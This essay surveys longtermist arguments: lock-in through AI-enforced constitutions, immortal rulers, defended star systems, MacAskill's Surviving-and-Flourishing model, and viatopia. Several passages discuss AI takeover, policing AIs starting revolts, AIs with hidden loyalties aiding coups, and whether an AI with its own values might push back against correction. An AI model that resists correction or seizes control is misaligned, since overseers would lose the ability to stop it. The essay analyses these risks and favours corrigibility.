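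Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to score.

### How long is long enough?

An effect can matter more than anything achievable in the near term without lasting a billion years. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health work in poor countries, which provides 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on pandemic prevention research, which slightly reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe. Tarsney assumes that, starting a thousand years from now, each year carries the same chance of an event that cancels the difference the research made. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the research saved, or, if humanity had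 died out, a new intelligent species might have replaced it.

According to the Global Priorities Institute, the research does more good if humanity goes on to settle space and that chance is below about 0.000135 a year, which means an average wait of about 7,400 years for the first such event. If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, the chance has to be below about 0.000000012 a year, an average wait of 83 million years. With more optimistic assumptions about the research and the size of a future civilisation on Earth, the chance can be as high as 0.006 a year, an average wait of about 170 years. Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious but not fatal problem for longtermism. He adds that some of the strongest results depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

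MacAskill disagrees with the many people who consider extinction the one event whose effects are sure to last. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if humans didn't. If these replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it seems. Anyone who believes that a human future would be better than these alternatives already accepts that we can predict how the quality of civilisations will differ in the far future.

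Still, the effects of most choices probably do fade over time. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that the far future may matter most when a philanthropist is deciding which cause to support, but thinks this is true of few other decisions. The case for preventing shortfalls requires only that a few decisions can have lasting effects.

### AI systems that enforce a constitution

MacAskill argues that past turbulence doesn't show that the future will be turbulent too. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the present variance in the value of the future, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

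*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, calls such an event *lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. By their definition, lock-in happens when the long-run outcome for some feature of society goes from very uncertain to having only a few likely possibilities. Society can therefore keep changing after lock-in, even though the event has already narrowed down where it will end up.

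Their main argument, as MacAskill retells it, starts with a country, company or alliance that dominates the world. It trains an AGI that understands a constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then makes every police and military robot obey that AGI. It stores copies in many places and, as newer systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

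Two countries could make an unbreakable treaty in the same way. Each would need to understand the other's AI systems well enough to verify that those systems would obey the treaty.

For any of this to work, developers must be able to give an AI a goal as complicated as a constitution without distorting it. The original AI must be able to recognise a change of goals in a successor that knows far more than it does. It must also be impossible for anyone to build an army outside the system's control.

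Keeping the copies safe is probably easier. Suppose there are ten copies, each with one chance in a thousand of failing in any year, and engineers replace any that fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 10⁻³⁰. But if there is also one chance in a million each year of an attack that destroys all ten, the arrangement will last about a million years on average, and adding more copies in the same places won't make it last longer.

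### Rulers who never die

Death has always limited how long one person can control a society. MacAskill imagines Stalin being able, in the 1950s, to upload his mind to a computer or train an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself, and without outside interference his regime might never have ended.

This requires either an accurate copy of a mind or a cure for ageing. It also requires the ruler not to have a change of heart, which could happen at any point in a life of a million years. A ruler who could edit their own beliefs and desires could prevent this. A religious believer, for instance, might make their faith so certain that no evidence could weaken it. MacAskill worries that ordinary people might edit their beliefs in a similar way under social pressure, to prove that they would never adopt an opinion their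 neighbours found shameful.

People could also choose the values of their successors. A dictator could design the whole population to be loyal, and then wouldn't need to spy on anyone. Moral progress could also stop if each generation designed the next to agree with it. Science is said to advance because younger scientists accept ideas that older ones reject, and moral progress may work the same way.

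All these methods depend on a detailed understanding of how minds store beliefs and desires. That understanding would probably come sooner for digital minds than for human brains, because engineers can read and alter a digital mind's code.

### Fewer shocks

Even an immortal ruler with loyal subjects could lose power to a plague, a foreign army or a new invention. MacAskill expects all three dangers to shrink. Advanced AI could predict natural disasters and help people prepare for them. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. And once a civilisation had discovered every important technology, no new one could upset it. The last claim assumes that the number of important technologies is limited. Schwitzgebel suggests that a very rigid system might be more likely to collapse, because it couldn't adapt to unforeseen problems.

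A government wouldn't need all these advantages from the start. Suppose that it secures power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Let h(t) be the chance per year, at time t, that such a government falls. The chance that it lasts until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The government can last forever only if its total risk over all time is finite, which requires its yearly risk to decline faster than 1/t. If it has a 10% chance of falling in each of these ever-longer periods, it will certainly fall eventually, but it has a 12% chance of surviving the first 20 periods, about 10 million years. If the chance of falling instead starts at 10% and halves with each period, the government has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

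Schwitzgebel's calculations give a very different result because he assumes that the risk in each century, or each million years, stays the same. With a constant risk, almost nothing lasts a billion years. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a civilisation can keep making itself more stable.

### Star systems that are easy to defend

*Beyond Existential Risk* names AI-enforced institutions and the division of space as the two most plausible mechanisms for lock-in. The second depends on *defence-dominance*, which means that territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. If star systems are defence-dominant, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, even against a much richer attacker.

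MacAskill gives several reasons to expect this. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light years. It couldn't aim at particular targets from home, because its information would be years out of date and the defender could keep moving the targets at random. The defender could surround the system with dust, which is extremely destructive to anything that hits it at close to light speed. And a defender who could credibly threaten to destroy everything of value would leave the attacker with nothing to gain.

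MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be defence-dominant, but he isn't confident. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until someone invented better weapons, so defenders in space would keep their advantage only if no later invention overturned it. His claim that defenders would see an attack well in advance depends on how fast the attackers travel. If a fleet sets out from 10 light years away at half the speed of light, defenders could see the launch ten years before the fleet arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have only about five weeks. Dust could force attackers to travel more slowly, which would give defenders more time. A defender's threat to destroy everything wouldn't deter an attacker who only wanted to eliminate a rival.

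Secure borders wouldn't stop all change. Groups could still trade star systems, give them away or persuade one another to adopt new values.

### Would AI-enforced rules really be permanent?

An AI that enforces a constitution for a million years would have to keep learning, because new inventions would raise questions its drafters never considered. If the AI's goals were in a separate file, engineers could protect that file with backups and error correction while the rest of the system learned. But today's AI systems are neural networks, and nobody knows how to separate their goals from everything else they have learned. New knowledge could therefore change how a system understands its goals.

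Suppose the constitution protects "persons", and the AI has to decide whether this includes a thousand minds that merge for an afternoon and then separate. The original copy of the AI may not help, because it has never encountered such minds. Teaching it about them could change its idea of a person too. The government could ban any reasoning that might alter the AI's goals, but that ban could stop much of philosophy and any technology that depended on it.

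This objection is stronger against the claim that a constitution will be preserved exactly than against the claim that it will have a lasting influence. The AI's idea of a person might change greatly and still depend on what the constitution originally said. But if nobody can predict how that idea will change, the people writing the constitution can't know whether they are making the far future better.

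Chance is another threat. Suppose a trillion AI systems police a civilisation, and each has a one in 10¹⁵ chance per year of starting a successful revolt. The yearly chance of a revolt is then about one in a thousand, so the constitution would last about a thousand years on average. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several systems to approve every important action. If a disaster required three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability would be only 10⁻¹⁸ per action. But identical copies would probably all fall for the same trick. Different kinds of AI would be less likely to fail together, but designers would have to give them all the same goals and keep those goals from diverging.

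Economic history provides more direct but mixed evidence about what lasts. Ord notes that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought forward something that would have happened anyway. Scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would ever have happened if it hadn't started as it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its invention may have made a lasting difference. Destroying something may also have more lasting effects than trying to preserve it. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect, helped wipe out their religion across Europe by 1350.

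Economists seldom study effects over longer periods, partly because they usually discount the future. At a 3% annual discount rate, everything after the first century makes up only about 5% of the total value of a constant stream of benefits. The historical evidence also comes from a world without AGI, immortal rulers or space settlement. It gives good reason to doubt that ordinary reforms will last, but it can't show whether these new mechanisms would make decisions last.

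### Laws for digital minds

*Beyond Existential Risk* lists the first legal framework for digital minds among the decisions that might affect the future indefinitely. An ordinary law on their status probably wouldn't have such a lasting effect, because a later legislature could repeal it. If the law granted digital minds rights that they would have received 50 years later anyway, it would give them 50 years of better treatment.

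But some laws could have effects that make them hard to change. If the law allows people to build digital minds that are willing servants, those minds won't campaign to change it. Digital minds' voting rights could be just as hard to withdraw once those minds outnumbered humans. Laws that protect digital minds from harm without giving them political power would be easier to revise in either direction.

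A law could also become permanent if it were in force when somebody created an AI-enforced constitution. It would have to survive without AI enforcement only until then, which could be much easier than Schwitzgebel's calculations suggest. Many laws last for decades, and when MacAskill wrote in 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. MacAskill suggests that even the framers of the US Constitution might have shaped the far future, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on their liberal ideas.

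Any estimate of the benefit must still account for the chance that lock-in never happens. Suppose that a better law would raise the value of the future from 0.10 to 0.12 if it became permanent, and that a campaign makes the law 5 percentage points more likely to pass. The campaign raises the future's expected value by 0.001 if the law, once passed, is certain to become permanent, but by only 0.0001 if there is a 10% chance that it will.

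### Shares of space

The division of space depends more on physics than on whether an AI can keep its goals. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every reachable galaxy. Robots on board could build industries when they arrived. Within the solar system, whoever captured most of the Sun's energy could have about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and might outgrow every rival without a war.

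The rules in force when space settlement begins could matter for a very long time. An auction, for example, would give most of space to the richest groups instead of whoever arrived first. A treaty signed today would affect the result only if countries still obeyed it when settlement began, and they might have little reason to if one of them was far ahead by then.

The division of star systems changes the value of the far future only if both the shares and the owners' values last. Suppose there is a 60% chance that star systems are defence-dominant and, if they are, a 40% chance that the owners' values stay much the same. A policy that moved 1% of star systems to a group with better values would then have only a 24% chance of having its full lasting effect. If star systems are easy to conquer, competition could undo the original division.

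### What would change the odds

Four questions matter most to whether decisions made this century could last, and evidence on each could change how likely that seems.

| Question | More likely to last if | Less likely to last if |
|---|---|---|
| Can an AI keep its goals while it learns? | AI systems still apply a constitution in the same way after long further training, even to unfamiliar cases | Modest amounts of training change how they interpret it |
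| Can AI systems catch one another's rare failures? | Different systems fail in different situations | The same trick works on all of them |
| Do institutions become safer with age? | The yearly risk of collapse falls quickly as they get older | The risk stays the same or rises |
| Can a star system resist a stronger attacker? | Defenders keep the advantage even against the best weapons that physics allows | Attackers can get past dust or arrive with little warning |

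Developers could begin testing the first two on current AI systems. Failures would be more informative than passes, because a system that reinterprets its constitution after a month of training is unlikely to preserve it for a million years, while one that passes could still fail later. Historians could study the third by comparing how often old and young regimes fall, although every regime they could study had mortal rulers.

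## What the shortfall means for long-term priorities

Even if some decisions made this century will last, people with limited time and money have to choose between helping humanity avoid catastrophe and improving the futures in which it does. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill compares these aims with a model that has only two factors. *Surviving*, S, is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century. *Flourishing*, F, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, on the scale where a best feasible future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then roughly

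S × F

The model assumes that nobody can now affect the chance of surviving later centuries.

### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill's example sets Surviving at 0.8 and Flourishing at 0.1, which is close to what he believes. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising Surviving to 1 would add 0.02, while raising Flourishing to 1 would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 0.1 to just 0.125 would add 0.02, as much as removing all risk of extinction and other near-term catastrophes.

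For any other inputs, the ratio between the two gains is

(S × (1 − F)) ÷ (F × (1 − S))

The first four rows of the table use MacAskill's figures. The others use inputs that are kinder to survival work.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
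| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Flourishing is the larger problem when S is greater than F, and Surviving is the larger problem when S is less than F. A reader who thinks a surviving future would be worth 0.9 should therefore care more about survival, even if catastrophe is unlikely. So should someone who expects catastrophe but thinks the survivors would do fairly well. In an online symposium that Tremlett hosted in March 2025, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, said that without one there was about a 90% chance of misaligned AI wiping out the biosphere this century. If he is right and MacAskill is right about Flourishing, the two problems are equally large.

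The ratio of 36 applies when each problem is solved completely, or when the same fraction of each is solved. One extra percentage point of Surviving adds 0.001, while one of Flourishing adds 0.008, so the ratio is only 8. If each factor rises by 1% of its present level, from 0.8 to 0.808 or from 0.1 to 0.101, the gains are identical. The model shows how much value is missing and where, but working out which work does more good also requires an estimate of how far a given amount of work would move each factor.

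MacAskill also suggests that people who are unsure of their inputs may have an expected ratio well above their median ratio, because some possible ratios are so extreme. But averaging ratios is misleading. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the third and fourth rows of the table. The two ratios average about 4,900, but the average gain from perfect flourishing (0.65) is only about seven times the average gain from perfect survival (0.09).

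The line between Surviving and Flourishing also depends on moral views. MacAskill counts a future as near-worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia that could never leave the solar system falls well inside that range, so a society that settled permanently into one would not have "survived". On a view that gives the same utopia 0.8, the society would have survived and nearly reached the best future. MacAskill acknowledges another awkward result, that some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive while others only lower Flourishing.

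### Worlds that needed saving

In the model, a world rescued from catastrophe is also as good, on average, as any other surviving world. Trammell (2018) questioned this in *Which World Gets Saved*. If people prevent a nuclear war, their world was evidently one where such a war was a serious possibility, and a world that prone to violence may have poor long-term prospects.

MacAskill gives a numerical example. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. The averages are the familiar 20% and 10%. Now suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that the world is badly run rises to

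(0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.95

The rescued future is therefore worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% in expectation, about a fifth of what it seemed. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.019 = 0.0038 instead of 0.02, and the ratio between the two problems rises from 36 to about 185.

A world that has been saved from catastrophe may also soon need saving again. If the risks in the example recur every century, a randomly chosen world has about a 41% chance of surviving the next ten centuries, but a world that has just needed saving has only about a 5% chance.

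How much this matters depends on the danger. The threat of an asteroid is unrelated to how well people govern themselves, so a world that deflected one would be as promising as any other. The correlation can also go the other way. MacAskill points out that if a given amount of computing power can support much more intelligence than people now think, AI takeover is more likely, but a civilisation that avoided it could create more value with the same computers. He thinks the pessimistic correlation is stronger, but says this is debatable. There is little reason to discount work on Flourishing in the same way, since a world that somebody has managed to improve isn't especially likely to be close to destruction.

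### What extra work would achieve

Working on a huge problem can be a poor use of effort if the problem is hopeless or plenty of people are already working on it. MacAskill expects far more effort to go into survival as the dangers become obvious, because most people don't want to die. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, but nobody has a comparable wish to see distant galaxies put to their best use.

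The trillion-dollar figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Tremlett objected in the symposium that departments use the $10 million figure to choose between much smaller investments, and that it may make no sense outside that setting. Americans also ranked extinction risk below healthcare and education in a survey by Coleman and colleagues, which suggests that the hidden demand for survival is weaker than MacAskill believes. But people are surely even less interested in long-term flourishing than in survival.

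That lack of interest also makes flourishing harder to work on. It may be easier to show people that they are in danger than to make them care about something new. Some improvements would also require sacrifices from people alive today, who might resist. A company can stockpile protective equipment or build a bunker by itself, but rules about space or the rights of digital minds usually need governments, often several at once. Many of these issues will also become urgent only once AI is very advanced. By then, AI systems may do most of the thinking about them, and work done now may be irrelevant.

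MacAskill argues that we should generally expect problems to differ less in tractability than in scale. Suppose each doubling of the resources devoted to a typical problem solves another 10% of it. Making the same progress on a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable. He thinks both extremes are rare. He adds that not knowing how tractable a problem is gives us a reason to investigate it. If there is a 10% chance that a neglected problem is as tractable as survival work, its expected tractability is at least a tenth that of survival work.

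He is most persuaded by the recent history of work on AI takeover. About a decade ago, hardly anyone could find a job or a worthwhile donation that would reduce the risk of takeover, and he was very sceptical of the field himself. Researchers then worked out what might help and founded organisations that could use money and staff. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and people are less likely to remember the speculative fields that never became useful.

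MacAskill roughly estimates that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times larger than the problem of catastrophe, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. If neglect and tractability cancel out, as he says, work on Flourishing does about 100 times as much good as work on preventing catastrophe. The two would be equally valuable only if Flourishing were 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable. Yet he concludes only that they are at least "in the same ballpark". He evidently doesn't trust the multiplication, with good reason, because it may count people's indifference twice, as both neglect and difficulty.

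So he thinks a sensible portfolio includes both kinds of work, and that people should often choose between them based on what they are good at. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* suggests that perhaps 15% of the work done by people in the movement should go to areas beyond the usual ones for now, and 30% or more later.

### The 2025 debate

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated this choice for a week in March 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked them whether an additional talented person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. Voters answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could give a reason.

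The definitions made the votes hard to interpret. "We" meant intelligent life that began on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and carried on a worthwhile civilisation, that would not count as extinction. Under that definition, Moorhouse thought extinction this century was much less than 1% likely. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at about 1–5%, mostly from scenarios in which an event kills humans and most other mammals and no species like us ever evolves again. One voter, William Kiely, ignored the definition because it changed the statement's meaning so much. Cotton-Barratt thought the risk of an AI catastrophe deserved the most attention but voted against the statement, because he classed most work on that risk as improving futures in which "we" survive. Somebody who agreed with him about what to do could easily have voted the other way, so the voters' reasons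 are better evidence of their views than their positions on the line.

Many of those reasons, in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), were about tractability. A voter called Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another accepted that a future's value could rise as much between 98% and 99% as between 0 and 1%, but thought extinction was one of the few events whose effects would endure. Andreas Mogensen similarly said in the symposium that the effects of efforts to change values and institutions are much more likely to fade unless lock-in is near. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely.

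On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that everyone has a reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Others doubted that survival was good in itself. One voter expected the future to contain more bad than good on its present course, and so thought preventing extinction would only multiply the harm. Michael St Jules sees no value in ensuring that future beings exist, but still wanted to improve the lives of the astronomical number who might. People can therefore put Flourishing first without accepting that an empty galaxy is a loss. Anthony DiGiovanni thought the most honest answer for an impartial altruist was that they had no idea.

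Several participants rejected the choice between Surviving and Flourishing. Dan Keys compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which may kill you, or ruin your life if you survive. The best way to raise Surviving might then also be the best way to raise Flourishing.

### When moral views disagree

People who agree on every practical question could still disagree about what to protect. In "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal weight to three views of value. One sets no limit on the value of goods or bads, another limits both, and the third limits only goods. All three give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1.

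This person must choose between the two options described earlier. The cautious option would probably lead to common-sense utopia, while the bold one has a 70% chance of eutopia but a 10% chance of dystopia.

| | No limits | Limits on goods and bads | Limit on goods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Cautious option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
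| Bold option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999 |

The obvious method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then has a value of

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.533

so it is as good as a gamble with a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The cautious option averages 0.53 and the bold one about −333, far worse than extinction.

This method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, which need not be true. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest comparing the views in pairs. On both the view with no limits and the view that limits only goods, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, so these two views plausibly agree on how bad the worst future would be. The two views that limit goods plausibly agree on how good the best future would be. Satisfying both conditions means multiplying every number in the "no limits"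 column by 10,000. The cautious option is then worth 501 in that column and the bold one 6,000. The averages become about 167 for the cautious option and 1,667 for the bold one, which reverses the ranking.

The rescaling also affects the comparison between Surviving and Flourishing. Suppose that Surviving is 0.8 and every surviving future is a common-sense utopia. Under the obvious method, Flourishing is 0.533, and the Flourishing problem is only 3.5 times as large as the Surviving problem. After the rescaling, a common-sense utopia is worth about 0.00026 of the best feasible future, and the Flourishing problem is about 15,000 times as large as the Surviving problem.

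Moorhouse and MacAskill distrust the obvious method, which sets the value of the best feasible future at 1 on every moral view, because its results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery cuts the value of a happy city to a billionth of what it was on a view that puts no upper limit on value, but barely changes it on the other views. It would be absurd to disregard a moral view because of a discovery in astronomy.

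The pairwise method has the opposite fault, because it lets almost any credence in unlimited value justify a 10% risk of dystopia. Someone who gave the unlimited view only a 9% chance of being right, and divided the rest equally between the other two, would still choose the bold option. Another approach scales each view by how much value varies across the futures a person expects. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, this puts the cautious option slightly ahead. They draw no firm conclusion about the choice, though they think unlimited views should probably count for more when every option is better than extinction.

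### Viatopia

A plan that works under many moral views would avoid some of this difficulty. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a condition from which society could find its way to a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up.

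MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, although most past designs now look dystopian. Protopians, a name from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the protopian approach works badly when many huge problems arrive together, because it gives no way to decide whether, for example, to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make society wiser and safer.

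His list of what a viatopia might need begins with things that would help a society whatever it wanted, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He models these on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. The other items would help a society choose well. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, and many futures should remain open.

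MacAskill and Ord have promoted an older idea, the *long reflection*, in which humanity would first make itself safe and then debate what the best future would be before committing to anything. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia. In another form, different groups might pursue their own ideals and bargain with one another, without ever holding a single great debate. This fits better with his view that trade is more likely than universal agreement to lead to a great future.

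The proposal leaves some hard problems unsolved. A viatopia has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, yet open enough to become almost anything, so its founders would still be making some rules nearly permanent. Its list of useful goods also favors some values over others. Someone who wants most of space left as a nature reserve, or who fears that wealth and technology will spread suffering, may not want a society to have more of both before it has chosen its values.

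*Viatopia and Buy-In* is optimistic about winning support. It argues that most people are satisficers, who are content once they have enough, and that advanced AI could easily give them more than enough while humanity moved towards deep reflection. But people who are happy with common-sense utopia may see no reason to reflect, and might stop there.

At the 2025 symposium, the philanthropic adviser Tyler John more cynically described efforts to change humanity's trajectory as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he admitted he was oversimplifying somewhat. Viatopia partly answers this criticism, since people pursuing it would protect a process instead of their own conclusions. But somebody would still have to decide which arguments count as better.

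The forum took up the essays again in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to put questions and criticisms to Moorhouse. The participant who wanted to improve the ship instead of aiming for the island was describing something close to viatopia, but MacAskill wants the ship to be able to reach the island, while the participant would have been satisfied with steady improvement.

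### What the main proposals would change

MacAskill warns that his concrete suggestions are brief and unvetted, and that some may prove harmful. The suggestions would affect different parts of the future.

Preventing autocracy would change who makes the later decisions. AI could help a small group seize power if the systems were loyal to one leader, if they had loyalties nobody could detect, or if only that group had access to the best tools for hacking and strategy. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They could also buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. MacAskill wants other democracies to build more of the world's advanced chips and data centres, so that no single country ends up with all the power. These measures help with both factors, since some dictatorships would be catastrophes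 and others merely poor futures. People already fear tyranny, so these may be the easiest of his proposals to win support for. Some of them conflict, however. He suggests speeding up AI development in democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, which could worsen an arms race.

Temporary rules would keep decisions open until people understood them better. MacAskill suggests that important new laws and institutions should lapse unless somebody renews them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The interim agreements helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

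Countries could agree that nobody may claim distant star systems without international consent. The agreement could take effect only once the space economy reached, for example, 1% of the size of Earth's, so countries would give up little by signing today. Present rules are more permissive, as a 2015 US law lets citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids. If star systems are easy to defend, delaying claims could preserve nearly all the value at stake, but only if a country with a large lead still honoured the agreement.

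Expiry dates are less reliable for the rights of digital minds, because those that had gained the vote could use it to stop that right from expiring. A trial period would therefore work better for protection from harm, or for the right to earn and own property, than for political power. MacAskill notes that renewal also gives every interested group a reason to spend heavily on influencing the outcome.

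AI that helps people reason could improve many decisions at once, which is especially attractive if the value of the future is a product of several factors. Developers could build tools for checking facts, making forecasts and negotiating agreements, and an independent agency could rate AI models on whether their users end up with more accurate beliefs. Donors could fund AI systems to research the long-term future as soon as the systems were good enough. MacAskill expects governments to be slow to use such advice because of procurement rules and privacy concerns. The same abilities could make AI more persuasive, so these tools might spread errors faster unless people can tell good advisers from bad ones. Better reasoning also helps people get what they want, which improves the future only to the extent that what they want is good.

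Giving AI systems good values would matter most if people came to rely on their advice or lost control of them. MacAskill distinguishes good values from *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets people correct or stop it, and from *control*, which means that it couldn't do harm even if it tried. A corrigible AI with no values of its own would help a selfish ruler as readily as a wise one. An AI with good character might push back, as an honest adviser would. MacAskill would ideally like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and to want whatever is really best. A slightly mistaken method of moral reasoning may correct itself, whereas an AI with slightly mistaken values will probably try to keep them.

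He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want models that are predictable and uncontroversial. Building them also conflicts with safety, because an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions is harder to correct. The benefit after a takeover is limited too, because developers who failed so badly that an AI seized control probably also failed to give it good values. Explaining his vote in 2025, Tremlett doubted that anyone could reliably set a superintelligent AI's values. He also knew of no uncontroversial value to add beyond those that efforts to control it would already include. Until developers can check what values a system has learned, corrigibility seems the safer priority, with good character added to it.

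Slowing the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would give people more time for all of this. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would prefer a slower transition, since they could lose power if the economy doubled every six months. Each country fears that the other would race ahead, but they could build trust by, for example, limiting how many power stations they add each year and checking that the other does the same. Forethought argued in October 2026 that the United States could slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is about nine times as much computing power for AI rather than a lead of a few months.

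Software is harder to limit than power stations. MacAskill notes that laws to slow software progress would be difficult to enforce, and that better software alone might make AI far more capable. He suggests requiring safety tests for any AI that companies use to develop AI. A country or coalition with a secure lead could also slow down on its own, although a single leader would increase the danger of autocracy.

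Even a short delay could help with Surviving. If companies had to wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, evaluators might find a dangerous flaw in it first. The delay would do much less for Flourishing unless governments used it to settle questions such as who may claim star systems or what rights digital minds should have. Settling them would probably take longer than a few months. Intelsat's members took about four years to negotiate their permanent agreements and bring them into force, and those agreements covered only a satellite network.
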